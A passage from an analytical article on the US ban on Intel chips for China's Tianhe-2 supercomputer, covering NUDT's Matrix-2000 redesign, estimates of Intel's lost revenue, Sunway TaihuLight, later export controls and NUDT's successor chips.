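The chip that NUDT installed differs from the one Lu described in 2015. Her diagram shows six supernodes and a 1 GHz clock, but the finished chip has four supernodes and runs at 1.2 GHz. In Lu's design, each core had its own vector memory and used a "very long instruction word" design, in which the compiler packs several operations into one instruction. In 2017 Dongarra described a simpler core with a conventional pipeline, and *MOCL* found no on-chip buffers of the kind Lu had listed. The finished chip also lacks the high-bandwidth memory in Lu's design.

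Dongarra thought that NUDT had achieved most of what was on Lu's slide, which is true of the speed and the general plan. The internal changes suggest that NUDT reworked an existing design after the ban, which would explain both the early confidence about 2016 and the later delay. Dongarra mentions "delays" without giving a cause, and problems with the memory or manufacturing would explain them equally well.

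### What stayed foreign

Matrix-2000 supplied about 92% of Tianhe-2A's peak performance, compared with the 88% that Xeon Phi had supplied in 2013. The other 8% came from the two Intel Xeons that every node still needed as host processors. Lu's 2015 slides had left open whether the host processor would be "Xeon or China CPU", and Feldman wrote that NUDT was keeping the Intel chips "at least for the time being".

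The upgrade increased the number of Xeons from 32,000 to 35,584, because NUDT added 1,792 nodes with two Xeons each. Neither Dongarra nor Feldman explains where the extra 3,584 came from. They were the same model as the originals, which was old by 2017, so NUDT had most likely bought them before August 2014 as spares or for the planned expansion. It had certainly obtained more than 32,000, since the TOP500 lists include a smaller copy of Tianhe-2 in the Chinese city of Lüliang, with the same Xeons and Xeon Phi cards. That machine stayed on the list after the Guangzhou upgrade. NUDT could also have bought the extra Xeons through an intermediary after the ban, but there is no evidence that it did.

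NUDT told Dongarra that a factory in China had made Matrix-2000, but "did not want to have the manufacturing process disclosed". Outsiders therefore could not check the claim or tell how much the factory relied on foreign equipment. The design may not have been entirely Chinese. Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, repeated a rumour that the cores were derived from the British company ARM's.

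The software drew on foreign work too. NUDT built its OpenCL compiler on LLVM, an open-source project that began in the United States, and the Xeons in the *MOCL* tests ran a version of Linux from the American company Red Hat.

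## What did the ban cost Intel, and did it hold China back?

Intel appears never to have published the value of the order it lost. The accelerators for the upgrade were probably worth between $25 million and $170 million, at most about 1% of Intel's data-centre revenue for 2015. The ban held back one computer, but China kept first place on the TOP500 list because a different Chinese team had a faster machine running on its own processors by June 2016.

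### The size of the lost order

The upgrade needed about 31,000 Knights Landing chips, depending on the model. When Intel launched the chip in June 2016, its list prices ran from $2,438 for the 7210 to $6,254 for the 7290. A cheaper model is also slower, so NUDT would have needed more of them:

| Model | Chips needed | List price | Total at list price | Total after a 70% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
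| 7210 | 35,000 | $2,438 | $85 million | $26 million |
| 7250 | 31,000 | $4,876 | $151 million | $45 million |
| 7290 | 27,000 | $6,254 | $169 million | $51 million |

These prices are for the socketed chip, because Intel never put the card version on general sale.

The discount comes from an April 2015 VR World story, which TOP500 relayed. VR World reported that Intel took nearly 70% off its processors and accelerators for the first Tianhe-2. It gave no source and admitted that Intel employees had disputed its information, though it thought they didn't know the terms of the deal. It also expected Intel to "finally make some real money" on the second sale, so that discount might have been smaller. But very large customers rarely pay list price, so the true figure probably lies between the last two columns.

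Intel reported data-centre revenue of $16.0 billion for 2015, up 11% on the year before. An order of $151 million would have equalled about three and a half days of that revenue, and an order of $45 million about one day. The comparison only shows scale, because Intel's annual report for 2015 still described Knights Landing as a product for 2016. If NUDT had also bought 36,000 new Xeons at an assumed $2,000 each, that would have added $72 million, bringing the highest total to about 1.4% of a year's revenue.

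Intel's investors do not seem to have worried about the ban. Intel held its quarterly earnings call on 14 April 2015, five days after the Wall Street Journal reported the refusal. Neither its executives nor the analysts mentioned the ban, according to the transcript, Statementdog's *英特爾 (INTC) 2015 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2015). The analysts asked mostly about weak PC sales, factory spending and a rumoured acquisition. One asked about demand from cloud and supercomputing customers. Chief executive Brian Krzanich talked about cloud companies in his reply, and kept to his forecast that data-centre revenue would grow by about 15% a year over several years.

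Growth in 2015 fell short of that forecast, but the lost order can't have been a major cause, because Intel could not have delivered many Knights Landing chips that year.

### The billion-dollar estimate

The press reported much larger figures. Scientific Computing World's *US government restricts Intel processors in China* values the Tianhe-2 upgrade alone at "up to $1 billion". *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*, an article from the investment site Motley Fool that Fox Business reposted, puts the loss at $1 billion to $1.3 billion for Chinese supercomputer upgrades in general. Neither article gives a source or a calculation.

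$1 billion is almost certainly far too high for the Tianhe-2 upgrade. That would be about $32,000 for each of 31,000 chips, five times the list price of the most expensive Knights Landing. Even if NUDT had planned to buy another 80,000 Intel chips, as some reports said, the price would still have been $12,500 each.

*High performance computing in US-China relations*, a 2015 briefing from the consultancy Thesigers, puts spending on the original Tianhe-2 at more than 2.4 billion yuan, or $390 million. That had to cover the cabinets, network and storage as well as Intel's chips. This also suggests that a figure of $1 billion makes more sense for several years of orders from all four institutions on the Entity List, but nobody has published a list of such orders.

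Retaliation by the Chinese government could have hurt Intel far more than the blocked sale did. Burt (2015) reports in *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* that Intel earned $10 billion a year from its operations in China, where it had 7,500 employees. The year before, it had agreed to invest $1.5 billion in Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-owned chip company, and another $1.6 billion in upgrading a Chinese chip plant.

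### The Aurora contract

In the week the ban became news, the US Department of Energy announced a $200 million contract with Intel and the computer maker Cray to build Aurora, a 180-petaflop supercomputer, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Its main processor would be Knights Hill, the planned successor to Knights Landing. The price is another reason to doubt the billion-dollar estimate, because the department expected a complete machine with nearly twice the planned speed of Tianhe-2 for a fifth of that amount.

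*High performance computing in US-China relations* suggests that Intel "appears to have hedged" its losses with the Aurora contract, and Fox Business suggests that deals like it could offset them. The Department of Energy sat on the committee that listed NUDT, so a link between the ban and the contract is conceivable, but neither publication offers evidence of one. Aurora is unlikely to have been compensation, because the department's laboratories had asked for bids in January 2014, seven months before BIS sent Intel its notice.

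Aurora would have been an unreliable way for Intel to make up for the lost Chinese sales. Delivery was not due until 2018, and Intel cancelled Knights Hill, the chip planned for it, in 2017. The Aurora that Argonne eventually installed uses different Intel chips.

### The case that the ban backfired

Many commentators in 2015 thought the ban was a mistake. In the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hsu reported that experts warned it could hurt American chipmakers in the long run and speed up Chinese chip development. The Register called this "blowback" and predicted that the Chinese government would spend more on processors to rival American ones.

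The Register also cited Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency. In the Washington Post that month, Hayden had described how the United States used to restrict exports of fast chips, with speed measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. When he took over the agency, he argued for looser limits, but still wanted limits for places such as Cuba and North Korea. He had come to think that the limits were damaging the American computer industry, which the agency depended on, and that the industry's health mattered more than a lead in speed over any one country.

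Hayden's argument applies much better to the broad controls of 2022 than to the Tianhe-2 ban. He was writing about limits on what the whole industry could sell to entire countries, which could plausibly cost it a large market. In 2014 BIS refused to let one company, Intel, sell to specific projects, which cost it perhaps 1% of a year's data-centre revenue.

American companies also kept almost the entire Chinese market for years. The research firm IDC counted 109 Chinese systems on the TOP500 list of November 2015, up from 37 six months earlier, and 108 of them used American processor technology. There was no sign yet that the ban had driven other Chinese buyers away from American chips.

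### Sunway TaihuLight

People who argue that the ban backfired most often cite Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2016, a year and a half after the US government refused to let NUDT have Intel's chip. TaihuLight ran Linpack at 93 petaflops, almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2, and used less power. Each of its 40,960 nodes had one SW26010, a Chinese processor with 260 cores and a peak of just over 3 teraflop/s, about the same as Intel's Knights Landing.

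However, a different team, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology, built TaihuLight for a centre in Wuxi, near Shanghai. Neither organisation was on the Entity List at the time. The research centre had been using its own ShenWei processors for years. Its previous machine, Sunway BlueLight, dates from 2011 and used the third-generation ShenWei, a 16-core chip that reached about 0.14 teraflop/s.

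In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) thought the embargo had led to a "more concerted effort" on Chinese chips but "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline", because the machine was already due to get the new ShenWei processor.

The schedule supports him, because only 22 months passed between the notice to Intel and TaihuLight's first place. In that time, a team starting from nothing would have had to design a processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them, build the computer and adapt its software. By June 2016, TaihuLight was running scientific programs well enough for three of them to be finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputer applications. NUDT needed more than three years for Tianhe-2A, even though it probably had a head start. The ban may have brought the Wuxi project more money or attention in its last stages,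 but it can't have been the reason for it.

The refusal also made little difference to the rankings. With Knights Landing, Tianhe-2 would have scored about 62 petaflops on Linpack and still lost first place to TaihuLight. If Zhang was right that the US really wanted to end Tianhe-2's run at the top, the ban failed, since China stayed in first place until 2018.

### What the ban achieved

The ban's official aim was to keep American goods out of nuclear weapons work, a much narrower goal than slowing Chinese supercomputing. By that standard, the ban largely worked. No evidence has emerged that NUDT got any Knights Landing chips, and Tianhe-2 ran at its 2013 speed for about 18 months to two years longer than it would have without the ban.

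The Register thought a shell company could easily buy the Xeons on the open market. Buying tens of thousands of unreleased Knights Landing chips that way without anyone noticing would have been much harder. NUDT's decision to design its own accelerator suggests it didn't think smuggling would work on that scale.

The redesign was expensive, but nobody knows exactly how much it cost. In the 2016 article that NLHPC reposted, the writer had "been hearing" that turning the Chinese chip from a prototype into a product took more than $500 million. That would be three to eleven times what the Intel chips would have cost. But the article deserves little trust on this figure because it also names the wrong chip, a Phytium processor instead of Matrix-2000. The redesign also gave NUDT a design team and software it could use again, which buying from Intel would not have done.

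The ban did not affect the 80,000 Intel chips already in Tianhe-2. If the Chinese military was using the machine for warhead research, it could continue at the old speed until the upgrade, and then use a faster machine whose accelerators no longer depended on an American licence.

The delay may have mattered less to civilian science than it seems. *High performance computing in US-China relations* reports that in June 2014 Tianhe-2 had 120 clients, who used only 34% of its capacity. Scientific Computing World cites a Chinese Academy of Sciences official, Chi Xuebin, who complained that money had gone into hardware and not software, so some users would need years to write their programs. The machine had only recently moved to Guangzhou, and demand probably grew later. But users who couldn't yet fill the computer they had didn't urgently need a faster one. Replacing Xeon Phi with an unfamiliar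 chip made their software problem worse, which may have hurt them more than the delay did.

### The rules that followed

From 15 August 2015, China required its companies to get a licence to export supercomputer hardware capable of 8 teraflop/s or more, and to give details of the product and the customer. *High performance computing in US-China relations* presents these controls as a response to the American ban. China's stated reasons were national security and the protection of its high-tech industry, and the same announcement restricted drone exports, so retaliation was at most part of the motive.

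The briefing is also wrong to claim that Tianhe-2 was the only Chinese machine fast enough for the rule to apply. Three of Tianhe-2's 16,000 nodes would have been enough to pass the 8 teraflop/s limit, so the rule could have covered quite small clusters, and BlueLight was about 100 times over the limit. The rule probably did little harm to the United States, which didn't need Chinese supercomputers.

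The American rules became both wider and stricter. In April 2021 BIS added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021):

- the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou;
- the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center and Sunway Microelectronics, both connected with the ShenWei processors;
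- Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, the chip designer.

BIS said the seven had bought American goods for activities that supported China's armed forces, its military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programs. It set a presumption of denial for licence applications involving any of them, whereas it had reviewed applications for the four institutions of 2015 case by case. The new rule also targeted companies that designed Chinese processors. Such companies may need foreign software and factories even when they don't need foreign chips.

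In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. As in 2014, it notified companies individually before publishing any rule, but this time the notices covered the whole country. General rules published in October restrict chips by performance, whoever the buyer is, and also restrict exports for Chinese supercomputers with a peak of 100 petaflops or more. NUDT had planned a speed of 100 petaflops for Tianhe-2, although there is no sign that BIS took the number from there. Policy has since loosened a little. In December 2025 President Trump decided to approve licences for certain advanced chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

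### NUDT's chips after Matrix-2000

TaihuLight would have existed without the ban, so the better evidence for a backfire is what NUDT did next. Its newer processor, the MT-3000, powers the "new-generation" Tianhe supercomputers. Lu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers*, describe the chip in detail. (The first author is Yao Lu of Beihang University, not Tianhe-2's designer Yutong Lu.)

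The MT-3000 puts 16 general-purpose processor cores on the same chip as four clusters of accelerator cores, so it doesn't need a separate Intel Xeon to run the program. It delivers 45.4 gigaflops per watt in 64-bit arithmetic, more than four times the figure for Matrix-2000. It also has the "very long instruction word" design and private vector memories that Yutong Lu presented in 2015 but that seem to have been missing from Matrix-2000. NUDT may have put the original design aside to finish Tianhe-2A and then returned to it.

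Memory bandwidth is still the chip's weak point. Lu and colleagues give the actual figure as about 120 gigabytes a second, no better than Matrix-2000's theoretical 154. The V100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2017, has 900. Low bandwidth is a serious handicap for large language models, because the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text.

The researchers worked around this by writing assembly code by hand and keeping as much data as possible on the chip. On a version of the Llama model with 7 billion parameters, their system produced 62% to 73% more output than two V100-class cards, and 67% to 84% more than an A800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The researchers matched the hardware on peak performance, so the result doesn't mean that a single MT-3000 beats a single A800. The Nvidia cards also ran DeepSpeed, a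 general-purpose software package, while the MT-3000 ran code written specially for it. The comparison shows that NUDT's chip can run language models well after a great deal of work. The researchers say its main uses are still in traditional scientific computing.

Yutong Lu now directs the national centres in Guangzhou and Shenzhen and is the chief designer of LineShine, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the machine took first place in June 2026 with a Linpack score of 2,198 petaflops. It still held first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine is in Shenzhen, at one of the centres that BIS listed in 2021. Unlike Tianhe-2, it has no separate accelerators, because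 its Chinese-designed LX2 processors have matrix units built in.

The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* treats China's LineShine as proof that export controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that China was hoping people would "ignore the details". LineShine came only fourth on a test that more closely resembles AI work, scoring less than half as much as the American machine El Capitan. The largest commercial AI systems are also not entered in the supercomputer ranking.

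Both have a point, but we can't learn much from either about the 2014 decision. LineShine came twelve years and several rounds of controls later, and China was already developing its own supercomputer processors before any of those controls. The clearest connection between the decision and LineShine is Lu, who lost her American supplier and went on to lead a record-breaking machine without one. The machine may not be free of foreign technology, however. Its processors use an instruction set from the British company Arm, and the designers have not said who manufactured them or how. NUDT also would not disclose this about the Matrix-2000 in 2017.
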